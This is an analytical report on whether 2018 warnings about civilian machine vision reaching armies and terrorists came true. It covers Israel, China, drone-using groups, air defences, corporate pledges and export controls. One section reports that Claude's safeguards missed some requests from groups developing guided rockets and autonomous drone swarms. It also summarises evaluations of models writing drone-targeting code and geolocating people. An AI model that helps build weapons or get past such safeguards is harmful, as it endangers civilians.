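Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus. The military's own use of commercial clouds grew quickly after October 2023. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the military's top information technology officer, said in a 2024 talk that AI had made the army much more effective in Gaza. Fortune (2025) reported that a screen behind her showed the logos of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services.

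Those logos are weak evidence about machine vision. In the same talk, Dembinsky said that the applications for marking bombing targets and the portal for live drone footage ran on the army's internal cloud, according to Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data*. She called that internal system a "weapons platform". The system became overloaded after the ground invasion, which was one reason the army turned to commercial providers. Much of what the army stored on their servers was audio. An Israeli investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported by the trade news site Data Center Dynamics, found that military intelligence kept billions of audio files with Amazon and on rare occasions used the stored data to confirm air strikes.

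The best evidence of commercial AI being used on drone video concerns Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. In July 2024 someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google's customer support for help making Gemini more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial footage, which it sometimes failed to analyse properly. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company. Google staff made suggestions and ran tests, and the customer later said the problem had gone away by itself.

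A former Google employee included the messages in a complaint to the US financial regulator in August 2025. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) made them public. The former employee argued that Google had misled investors, because its published principles at the time ruled out AI for weapons, and also linked the request to operations in Gaza, but without specific evidence. CloudEx and the Israeli military did not respond to the newspaper.

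Google did not deny the exchange but said its staff had given standard help-desk information, as they would to any customer. It added that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, "which makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

The word "impossible" is too strong. Google's separate service for tracking objects in video is free for the first 1,000 minutes a month and costs 15 cents a minute after that, so $200 would cover about 39 hours of video a month. That would be plenty for testing an idea but very little for an army that flies drones all day. Gemini's prices are different, and the small bill covers only one account.

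The request is therefore good evidence of a trial but not of regular use, which claim 1 requires. It is more striking for how soon it came, only seven months after Google released Gemini. The customer did not need a special contract or, as far as the messages show, any fine-tuning. Project Maven's first model needed a startup, $120,000 and labelled drone footage, whereas by 2024 a person with an ordinary cloud account could ask a general model to look for armoured vehicles.

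Microsoft's case was mostly about phone calls and did not involve interpreting images. In May 2025, the company said it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own computers. In August, the Guardian reported that Microsoft's servers held a large archive of Palestinians' calls. In September, after a new inquiry, Microsoft cut off a unit of the Israeli defence ministry from some services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

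### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's most notorious targeting software is also mostly irrelevant to the 2018 warnings about machine vision. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a system called Lavender had scored most residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers told them that a person's score rose for reasons such as being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. The system's sources included photographs, but it mainly looked for patterns in people's communications and movements. The army described it as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists.

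One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's proposals, mostly to check that the target was a man. This would be some of the best evidence for the fifth claim, that human review weakens, but Lavender is not machine vision. The case suggests that the academics were right that officers would rush their reviews, but that the danger was not specific to image recognition.

A second system, the Gospel, proposes buildings to attack. Israel has not published what data the Gospel uses, but the data could well include drone or satellite images. Commentators often discuss the two systems together. Opinio Juris' *Upstream Harms* (2026), a legal commentary, describes Israeli systems that can "'generate' targets almost automatically" and then discusses the cloud companies. Readers could easily conclude that Google or Microsoft software picks the targets, but nobody has shown this.

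In 2019 the Israeli state-owned arms maker Rafael said its Spice 250 glide bomb could use deep learning to recognise targets, but it did not say that the system was built from a civilian model. There is no public evidence that Israel has used an open-source detector in a weapon, so its record does not support claim 2.

| Israeli system | Main data, according to reports | Evidence about civilian machine vision? |
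|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in Gaza | Photographs and drone footage | Yes, from Google and Corsight |
| Gemini on aerial video | Drone footage | Yes, but only of a trial |
| Lavender | Communications and movements | No |
| The Gospel | Not published | Impossible to say |
| Commercial cloud storage | Largely audio | No |

### Military-civil fusion in China

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's policy of having civilian and military organisations share technology and resources. It grew out of Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy of encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, which he hoped would help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao's government introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. Xi's government wants the army to draw on private companies and civilian universities, and it has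 changed procurement rules to let them compete for military work.

This history comes from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's 2025 study for Georgetown's CSET, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. They add that Beijing now uses the term less often in public, though its goals seem the same.

A forecast about China is much less impressive than one about the United States because the Chinese government had announced the transfer as an aim. Anyone could have predicted in 2018 that its army would try to use civilian machine vision. Google's employees, by contrast, were warning about a transfer that their company played down. It is harder to determine whether China's attempt worked.

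### Free detectors in Chinese research

Chinese military researchers quickly adopted Western detectors and published their work. Barker (2021), in *Giving Precision Munitions ‘Eyes’ and a ‘Brain’*, reviewed 16 Chinese papers on recognising military targets. The papers most often discussed two detectors, Redmon and Farhadi's YOLO and its rival SSD300. Many of the researchers said they wanted to help build guided weapons. One team trained a network to pick out American military aircraft parked among civilian ones and reported an accuracy of about 92%. Another adapted YOLOv3 to find vehicles from the viewpoint of a cruise missile.

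Redmon and Farhadi released YOLOv3 in April 2018, and by 2020 a Chinese student had written a master's thesis on using it to find military targets. Military research thus followed the civilian release by about two years.

The researchers acknowledged that graphics processors were expensive, that small or tightly packed objects were hard to detect, and that combat would be messier than their tests. Several also lacked images. The student found that an internal military image collection had too few examples and too few kinds of target, so he added images from public sources and labelled them by hand. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese defence experts also listed obstacles to fielding military AI.

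A dataset of 608 pictures of American and allied warships surfaced in 2023. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, describe finding it on Roboflow, a website where people share images for training detectors. It was called *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's Shield", the Chinese nickname for the American navy's Aegis combat system. Somebody had drawn boxes around the ships' radars and missile launchers, whereas most academic work on ships labels only the whole vessel.

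Gupta and colleagues trained a free YOLOv8 detector on the pictures. It scored a mean average precision of 0.926 on the dataset's own test images, at the lenient 50% overlap threshold. They then built a computer model of an American destroyer at sea and rendered it from many angles, as a small drone or a satellite might see it. On these images the score fell to 0.411. About 85% of the detector's boxes were correct, but it found only a quarter of the radars and launchers. On views from almost directly overhead, the score was 0.18.

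They doubted that any military would field such a detector, though they thought a small set of real images could make it powerful. The account's name suggested a link to ShanghaiTech University, but they could not tell whether a navy scientist, a university researcher or an undergraduate hoping for a job in the arms industry had made the labels. The dataset is therefore evidence of how little someone needs to start building such a detector, but very weak evidence about the Chinese navy.

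Barker pointed out that American forces can also study the weaknesses of the same free detectors and train against them.

South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI turns commercial satellite into a spy tracker* reports that a military team claims to have tracked small moving objects in video from the civilian satellite Jilin-1 with 95% accuracy. The team said its software could run on satellites already in orbit, but did not say it was doing so.

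### Who sells AI to the Chinese army?

Procurement records are closer to real use than research papers are. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese army awarded in 2023 and 2024, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were what they call nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report being owned by the state. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

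Among the 338 suppliers, state-owned companies received about 63% of the published contract value and nontraditional vendors about 26%. The average contract was worth roughly $747,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor. The contracts with published prices totaled $535.5 million, not much more than the $480 million limit of the single Maven contract that Palantir won in 2024. Many Chinese contracts are secret, so these figures can't be used to compare total spending, but they suggest that the public notices are mostly for small projects.

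The contracts are also not all for machine vision. McFaul and colleagues counted anything that supports AI or autonomous systems, including logistics software and virtual reality. Even suppliers known for vision may have sold the army something else. PIESAT, a satellite-data company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, advertises automatic target recognition, but the PIESAT contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe were for data analysis, a drone training simulator and a way to display information about the sea. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which specialises in computer vision, won contracts for processing sound and magnetic signals.

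A few civilian universities took on work closer to military targeting. Tsinghua University, one of China's best, won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which McFaul and colleagues think could help test how drones aim. East China Normal University, which an Australian research institute had rated a low risk for military ties, was to supply software that lets an unmanned vehicle interpret its surroundings.

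The clearest success of military-civil fusion in the study is the TB-001 drone. Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016 by a former fighter-jet designer, sold it to the Chinese military's Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance near Japan and Taiwan. The sale shows that a private company can supply the military with a complete weapon, but not whose software, if any, interprets the drone's pictures.

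### What the army has asked for

Contract notices name the winner but often give little detail about the product, while requests for bids are more specific. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 requests for bids from the same two years. The army wanted software to combine satellite, radar and video images for recognising targets, to spot camouflaged people and to assess the damage after a strike. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, the early steps of an attack, which Maven's detectors are also used for.

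The army published the requests partly to attract companies that had never worked for it. Budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, so many of the projects were probably experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They also caution that the Chinese word for "target" can mean "object" and is part of the usual term for object detection. A translated request for "target detection" may therefore mean only object detection, especially if it gives no details.

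Reuters reached similar conclusions from its own review of hundreds of papers, patents and tenders, in a report The Jerusalem Post published in October 2025. About two dozen of the tenders and patents were for drones that would recognise and track targets or fly in formation. Landship, a company that fits AI systems to military vehicles, advertised software that quickly identifies targets in satellite images. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, and the extent to which China has deployed such systems is a state secret.

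The army also wants ready-made civilian products. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions requests for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs. In August 2025 a unit asked for a system, built on a language model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that would compare images among other tasks. Like the Israeli customer that experimented with Gemini, the unit hoped that a general model could do some of the work of a specialised detector. State media have shown armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills, but this doesn't prove that the dogs recognise anything.

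China therefore gets about half a mark for claim 1. No public document shows a Chinese unit regularly using civilian software to search its satellite images, though an army publishing this many requests probably does so at least sometimes. Claim 4 scores lower because it is about tools that gradually come to be used for targeting, and the Chinese researchers were aiming at weapons from the start. Claim 2 requires a free detector to have run on a weapon in combat, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

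### Comparing the evidence

There is much less evidence for Israel than for China, but it is more convincing. It comes mainly from anonymous officials, one whistleblower's documents and a few company statements, yet it describes people using civilian software during a war. Google also confirmed the Gemini exchange, although it disputed its importance. The evidence for China includes thousands of official documents, which are normally better evidence than anonymous sources, but they record what the army wanted or ordered, and a purchase order can end in a failed prototype.

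Israel buys from American companies whose employees protest, talk to reporters and can complain to an American regulator, while China buys from Chinese companies, where no comparable insider has come forward. The lack of proof that Chinese units use civilian detectors is therefore much weaker evidence that they don't than a similar lack of proof would be for Israel.

The Chinese record is also hard to check. McFaul and colleagues could see only unclassified notices, and companies that do well on public contracts may go on to win secret ones. Probasco and colleagues quote requests that are no longer online, and they withheld the references because the documents are sensitive. Reuters' similar findings offer some support, but both sets of findings depend on what the Chinese army chose to publish.

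Israel has not disclosed how many people its face recognition misidentified, whether a match ever led to a strike, or whether software from a civilian company labels objects on the army's drone-video portal. Outsiders do not know which Chinese products passed their trials, how accurate they are or which units have them. Much of what is known about Russian drones comes from Ukrainians who took the wreckage apart, but outsiders have had no similar opportunity to examine the Chinese army's equipment.

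## Have terrorists and small groups used it, and has defence kept up?

Terrorists and other small groups have attacked with drones many times since 2018, but there seems to be no well-supported public case in which one of their drones found its own target through a camera. On present evidence, claim 6, that such groups would use vision-guided autonomous attacks, has therefore not come true.

Claim 7, that attack would outpace defence, is partly true. Ukraine learned to stop most slow drones, but in late October 2026 about two in five of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4s were getting past its defences. As of August 2026, Israel had not found a reliable way to stop cable-guided drones.

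### Drones that people fly

The Islamic State and Hamas were already attacking with human-piloted drones when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* appeared. Brundage and colleagues attributed these attacks to cheap hobby drones, which are easy to load with explosives. They saw "few obstacles at present" to a moderately talented attacker doing great physical harm with AI.

The best-documented user since then is Hezbollah, an Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon. It too relies on people to fly its drones. Stracquadanio (2026), in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*, reports that Hezbollah released its first video of a fibre-optic drone attacking an Israeli tank in late March 2026. A military expert close to the group says the drones cost $300 to $400 each. Hezbollah appears to make them locally with 3D printers and civilian electronics.

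This is a transfer of civilian technology, but not of machine vision. Brundage and colleagues thought AI would reduce the skill an attacker needed. Video games and flight simulators seem to have done that for Hezbollah. Hamzé Attar, a defence commentator, told Stracquadanio that people in their thirties and forties grew up with PlayStations and know how to handle a joystick.

Hezbollah claimed more than 70 attacks with explosive drones between March and 16 August, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026). A group attacking about three times a week needs only a few good pilots, whereas Ukraine uses more than 200,000 drones a month and is short of good pilots.

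Other groups have armed drones, but there is little public evidence of how they guide them. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that drones played a key role when Islamic State West Africa Province attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in October 2025. *Sudan's drone war* (Bellini, 2026) describes how the fight between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces became a drone war. Latin American drug cartels use drones too. None of this is evidence of machine vision, because human pilots could have flown all of these drones.

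### Two projects that went further

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two small teams that used the company's AI model, Claude, to write software for guided weapons.

A cell in northern Yemen was developing a rocket to home in on its target in the last phase of flight. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Missiles can also home in on radar signals or heat, so the rocket may not have used machine vision.

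The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement, control that part of Yemen. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026) reports that Hazam al-Assad, a member of their political bureau, called it "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources. The Houthis govern territory and have an army, so they are a poor example of a small group.

The other team came much closer to what people feared in 2018. In mid-May 2026 a few Russians, whom Anthropic believes to be freelancers, began using Claude to develop a swarm of FPV drones. They designed the software to choose targets, including people, and to order detonation without human approval. They trained a vision model on Ukrainian combat videos they had collected and tested some of the software on real circuit boards. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

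Anthropic could read what both teams typed, which is better evidence of their intentions than a manufacturer's brochure would be, but weak evidence of what they could build. Anthropic reports no attack by the swarm. The Russians also claimed that their defence ministry funded them, which Anthropic could not verify. If the ministry did fund them, an attack with their drones would arguably have been an attack by the Russian state.

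| Group | Weapon | Who or what chooses the target | Used in an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State and Hamas, before 2018 | Drones | A person | Yes |
| Islamic State West Africa Province, 2025 | Armed drones | Not established | Yes |
| Hezbollah, 2026 | Cable-guided FPV drones | A pilot | Yes |
| Cell in northern Yemen, 2026 | Guided rocket | Not established | No, one failed test |
| Russian freelancers, 2026 | Swarm of FPV drones | Software, by design | No, bench tests only |

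### Killing by facial recognition

Brundage and colleagues gave a reason to expect drones that pick faces out of a crowd. Finding particular people takes a lot of work, so an attacker normally has to choose between attacking many people and attacking particular ones. Software that recognises people would reduce the need to choose.

There is no well-supported public case of a drone killing someone it had identified by face. The closest case is Israel's use of face recognition in Gaza, where reporters have documented arrests and interrogations but no strike resulting from a match.

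Drones do increasingly kill chosen victims, if "chosen" includes people a pilot follows down a street on live video without knowing their names. In *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?*, Greenwood (2026), who keeps a database of such attacks, writes that deliberate killings of civilians with small drones have become far more common since early 2024. Armies do this too, so the trend is not mainly due to terrorists.

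Someone who wants to kill a particular person with a drone also has to know roughly where to send it, and face recognition can't help until the drone is close. Anthropic argues in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) that people have been protected less by secrecy than by the cost of paying analysts to search for them. That cost is falling. The company asked models to work out where 6,000 social-media photographs had been taken, and its best model placed nearly a quarter of them within a kilometre. In another test, six models tried to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts. At least one model came within a kilometre for 8% of the users, though Anthropic attributes about a sixth of those successes to chance. If AI makes assassination easier, it may do so by finding the victim's neighbourhood, with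 a person still flying the drone.

### Why is there no clear case?

The simplest explanation is that piloted drones are good enough. Ukraine and Russia adopted terminal guidance largely because of jamming. Hezbollah avoided jamming by controlling its drones through a cable, so automation would help it little.

Brundage and colleagues noted that developed countries have reasonably effective controls on explosives. Those controls may well have stopped more lone attackers than any shortage of software. They can't explain the restraint of Hezbollah or the Islamic State's branches, which have plenty of explosives.

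The software is also still difficult to write. Anthropic had AI models write code to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle that was already marked in the first video frame. Claude Opus 5 did best. Its code hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, but the rate across all nine settings was 20%, and no model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit the target on 1.6% of launches. A group with no engineers could not have relied on these models for a weapon. But companies in Ukraine already make guidance modules for under $100, and a group that got hold of one would not need to write the software.

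Poor reporting may also be hiding cases. Ukrainian investigators take apart Russian wreckage and publish details of the parts, and few other wars get such attention. A video from a drone that has locked on to a truck looks much like one from a drone with a steady pilot. It would not be very surprising if some group had already used terminal guidance unnoticed, which would make claim 6 half true. Self-targeting is even harder to confirm, since even in Zaporizhzhia the evidence for it depends on code that only Ukrainians are known to have read.

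The verdict on claim 6 is therefore provisional. It is weakest for drug cartels, armed groups in Myanmar and lone attackers, and a closer search of those cases could change it.

In 2026, specialists still described terrorist use of AI as a future threat. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to help extremists mainly with propaganda, recruitment and planning, and writes that it "will not transform terrorism overnight". Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, reported experts' warnings about much the same technologies as in 2018. After eight years, Brundage and colleagues' claim about "few obstacles" looks too pessimistic, at least for attacks that depend on AI.

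### Ukraine's air defences

The most useful interception figures come from 2025 and 2026, so they show whether defence caught up later but not whether a gap opened by early 2023, as Claim 7 predicted. Most come from Ukrainian officials, who want allies to see that their air defences work.

Ukraine's interception rate fell in 2025, then rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March 2026, while Russia was breaking its own record for air attacks (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*). That halves the number of drones getting through, from about 200 in every 1,000 to 100, but Russia could cancel the gain by launching twice as many.

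Russia also began launching faster drones. Ukraine's mobile teams, which shoot at drones with guns, used to have about a minute to react, but may have as little as six seconds against the faster ones, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026).

In late September 2026 Ukraine was destroying 55% of jet-powered drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Days later the air force announced that it had shot down or jammed a record 84% of them, though that seems to have been an unusually good day (NV, 2026, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*). A month later the General Staff said Ukraine was intercepting nearly 60% of Geran-4 jet drones, and 80% in some attacks (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones*). The Geran-4 is only one model, so the rise from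 55% to nearly 60% may not mean much.

Defence had therefore largely caught up with slow drones by the spring of 2026, but fell behind again when the drones changed. Russia evidently expects to keep this lead. President Zelensky, citing internal Russian documents, said it planned to spend heavily on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, and Zoria puts the sum at $12 billion.

### Interceptors that use machine vision

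Ukraine has started to automate shooting down drones because six seconds is very little time for a person to notice one, aim and fire. By October 2026 it had more than a dozen gun turrets with computer vision near Kyiv. An air force reserve officer explained in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that the turrets destroy jet drones on their final approach by filling the air with shrapnel.

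*ШI-перехоплення* (Богапов, 2026) reports that a system from the Ukrainian accelerator Brave1 automates 95% of the process of intercepting a Shahed and passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region. The 95% is the share of the work the software does, so it doesn't show how often the system stops a drone.

Machine vision is probably easier to use for defence than for attack. The sky is a plainer background than a village, and a drone has no people on board, so a mistake usually does less harm unless the object is a passenger plane. Brundage and colleagues listed image recognition among the ways to detect drones, so they partly anticipated this.

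It is too early to credit machine vision with the better interception rates, because fighter jets, mobile gun teams and interceptor drones with human pilots all contribute, and a dozen turrets cannot protect a whole country. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) also warned that problems with Starlink, the satellite internet service, threatened Ukraine's progress. If crews rely on Starlink to pass on data about approaching drones, they have another reason to automate.

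### Where attack kept its lead

Attack was clearly ahead of defence in southern Lebanon. Hezbollah's drones flew there undetected and hit the weak spot of an Israeli Merkava tank, according to *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat* (Diamond, 2026). Crissy reports that Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures by August but that the drones still threatened its troops. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, was surprised that a military so aware of drone developments had not prepared for them.

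Brundage and colleagues expected armies to keep their advantage in money and technology. Israel kept that advantage but still could not quickly protect itself from a $400 drone.

The 2018 warnings predicted that the gap between attack and defence would be widest at poorly protected places. Greenwood's account of attacks on civilians, most of whom have no jammer, turret or net, is the best support for that. But Greenwood dates the sharp increase in these attacks to 2024, after the forecast's deadline, and human pilots do much of the killing.

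Interception rates leave out cost, which is the other half of the test. Brundage and colleagues also worried about cost, which they called the cost-exchange ratio. A defender who fires a $1 million missile at a $50,000 drone spends far more than the attacker, even if the missile never misses. An interceptor drone that costs $5,000 and hits one time in three brings the cost of each kill down to $15,000, less than the price of the attacking drone. Cheap interceptors could therefore reverse the ratio even with a mediocre hit rate, which is a good reason to expect the gap to narrow for countries that can mass-produce them.

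Claim 7 deserves about half a mark. Attack outpaced defence in some places, but the good evidence dates from after the deadline, and most of the advantage came from cheap airframes, cables and jet engines rather than machine vision.

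## Did protest, pledges and export controls slow the transfer?

Protest, pledges and export controls mostly changed who supplied machine vision to armed forces. There is little evidence that they kept it from anyone for long. These attempts help show whether the warnings prevented anything, and they settle claim 8, that cloud companies and hardware makers can be points of control. The stricter reading of that claim requires a case in which a company's restrictions left an armed force or group without machine vision for about a year.

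### Google's pledge

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, about a week after telling staff that it would not renew its Maven contract. It promised not to use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, gave Google's customers the same assurance. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that dozens of employees had resigned in May.

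"Vague" was a fair description of Google's *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Injuring people is arguably not the principal purpose of software that labels trucks in drone video, and Google had called its Maven work "non-offensive" from the start. By the company's own account, the pledge might not have forbidden the contract that prompted it. Google also said it would consider whether a technology was unique or generally available, and whether it was providing general-purpose tools or a custom solution. Those criteria would have favoured supplying TensorFlow, which anyone could download, and counted against building Colonel Cukor a map of detections.

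Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and the company still sought military business while it was in force. By November 2021, *Wired* had reported that Google was courting the Pentagon again. In July 2024, Google staff advised a customer with an Israeli military email address on making Gemini better at spotting soldiers and armoured vehicles.

In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that when AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the promises. In the post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that AI had changed a great deal since 2018. They argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight,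 due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), but "appropriate" is as loose here as in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In a letter to Google, Senator Markey's office complained that the post used vague language and never openly acknowledged what the company had dropped.

Google's refusal in 2018 had made room for competitors, but by May 2026 the company had a new Pentagon AI contract. Kraus points out that when Anthropic, another AI company, resisted the Pentagon's push to widen the military uses of its models, Google was among the companies more willing to agree.

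### Did the protest delay Maven?

Kraus thinks the military's adoption of AI looks inevitable from a distance. The company's algorithms ended up in Afghanistan despite the outrage, and Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place. But a member of the Maven team, in a LinkedIn post about the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, blamed the resistance at Google for delaying Maven. He said the ten civilians who died would otherwise be alive.

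These two views can't both be right. If other companies easily replaced Google, the protest achieved little but also caused no deaths. If the protest delayed Maven by years, it worked as the protesters hoped, and they are accountable for what happened during the delay.

The evidence fits Kraus's view better. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in the year of the protest and kept Google's algorithms after the contract ended. Apple caused the interruption in early 2020. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time the programme lost.

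The theory that protest delayed the transfer has some merit. Google had some of the world's best vision researchers, and four years later Maven's models were still poor at recognising tanks in snow. But before the public protest began, Cukor had already failed to get Google's best-known laboratories to work on Maven, so he can't blame the protesters for their absence.

The Kabul claim is true only if the protest slowed Maven and a faster Maven would have been running on that drone that day, detected something the crew missed, and led the officers to hold their fire. If each of these steps had an even chance and was independent of the others, the chance of all four would be about 6%. The last two are especially doubtful, because American analysts had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State bomber, and an object detector can't tell one from the other. The best case for the claim is that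 a detector might have drawn attention to the children near his car.

Some Maven veterans argue more broadly that good software would save lives. One Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson that people always say this and "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that software can obviously help by spotting civilians whom people overlook, but he thinks the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

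The protest probably had a larger effect on who got the business. Palantir's relationship with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team said the project "brought Palantir back to life". Cukor was talking to several organisations about a display in 2018, so Palantir might have won that work anyway, but Google's departure removed a much richer rival. The Pentagon's secrecy about Maven after the dispute also made the programme harder for outsiders to examine, and the protesters had wanted neither result.

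### Redmon's withdrawal and the licences

Joseph Redmon, who created the YOLO detector, announced on Twitter in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* reports that he was replying to Roger Grosse, a machine-learning professor in Toronto. A major AI conference had just asked authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, and Grosse asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of them. Redmon gave himself as an example, writing that he had loved the work but that the military applications and privacy concerns "became impossible to ignore".

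Other researchers objected. Grosse thought that predicting the effects of research took expertise and should be left to specialists. Redmon called this "a really bad argument". Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, said Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness. Others suggested that he work only on something like medical images.

Redmon had concrete reasons to worry about military use. He had helped develop XNOR-Net, a way of running neural networks on weak hardware. Farhadi, his co-author on YOLO, co-founded Xnor.ai, the startup whose Maven work Apple ended in early 2020.

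Redmon's withdrawal had no visible effect on the development of YOLO. Other developers released YOLOv4 in April 2020, two months after his announcement, and YOLOv5 that June. Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs YOLOv5. If Redmon had continued, the drone's designers might have used one of his versions instead, but it is hard to see what else would be different.

This is a poor test of his argument, though. Redmon said that face recognition would not get built if enough researchers thought about its harms, and he was one researcher. YOLO was also already public. A collective refusal before publication might have delayed a detector of this quality by months or years, but several competing detectors existed by 2018, so many people in many countries would have had to refuse.

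Developers can also use a licence to forbid military use, but Redmon had put his code in the public domain and told people to do whatever they wanted with it. The developers of YOLOv5 require people who pass on modified versions to share the source code, but they allow any use. Open-source licences normally do, because the standard definition of open-source software doesn't permit restrictions on fields of use.

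Some AI developers do write such restrictions, but there seems to be no public case of one enforcing them against an army or an arms maker. The best-known breach involved a language model. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's freely downloadable Llama models, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take back a file the researchers already had. Enforcement is even harder against an army that keeps its software secret, because the developer would first have to find out what was in the weapon.

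### The export control of 2020

The American government had stronger powers than Redmon or Meta, and it used them sparingly. From 6 January 2020, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to send certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said the software might provide "a significant military or intelligence advantage". Companies feared that the rule would cover all sorts of AI products.

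It covered only software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse satellite or aerial images and similar data, and only if the software met all four of these conditions:

- It has a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house.
- It adjusts those examples to a standard size, colour and rotation.
- It trains the network on them.
- It then finds objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples.

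This rule required a licence only for programs that met all of its conditions. Developers can train YOLO by typing commands, and it doesn't work by matching rotational patterns, so the rule almost certainly didn't cover it. American export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can download. The bureau had therefore controlled one kind of commercial product for analysts, but not the free tools that a student could fine-tune on pictures of tanks.

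The control was also temporary. It could last one year, with up to two extensions while the United States sought agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The bureau's second extension, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), moved the end date to 6 January 2023. It said the group did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic and had little time for the proposal in 2021. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022) reported that the bureau hoped to get the software controlled at the group's 2022 meeting. For any further extension, the under secretary in charge of the bureau would have had to formally find that it served the national interest.

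The regulation contains no such extension. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table, still gave the January 2023 date in June 2026, and nobody had amended it since January 2022. The software's entry is still there, but so is one for an epoxy whose end date passed in 2016, so the bureau evidently doesn't remove expired entries. Unless the bureau moved the software to another category, the control lapsed about half a year before the first reports of vision-guided drones in Ukraine. Software no longer controlled under the table falls into a catch-all class, and exporters can send it to most countries without a licence.

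A rule this narrow seems unlikely to have slowed any of the transfers in Ukraine. It was aimed at the analysis of satellite and aerial images, the subject of claim 1, while Russian and Ukrainian developers mostly used free software and drone video.

### How Nvidia's computers still reached Russia

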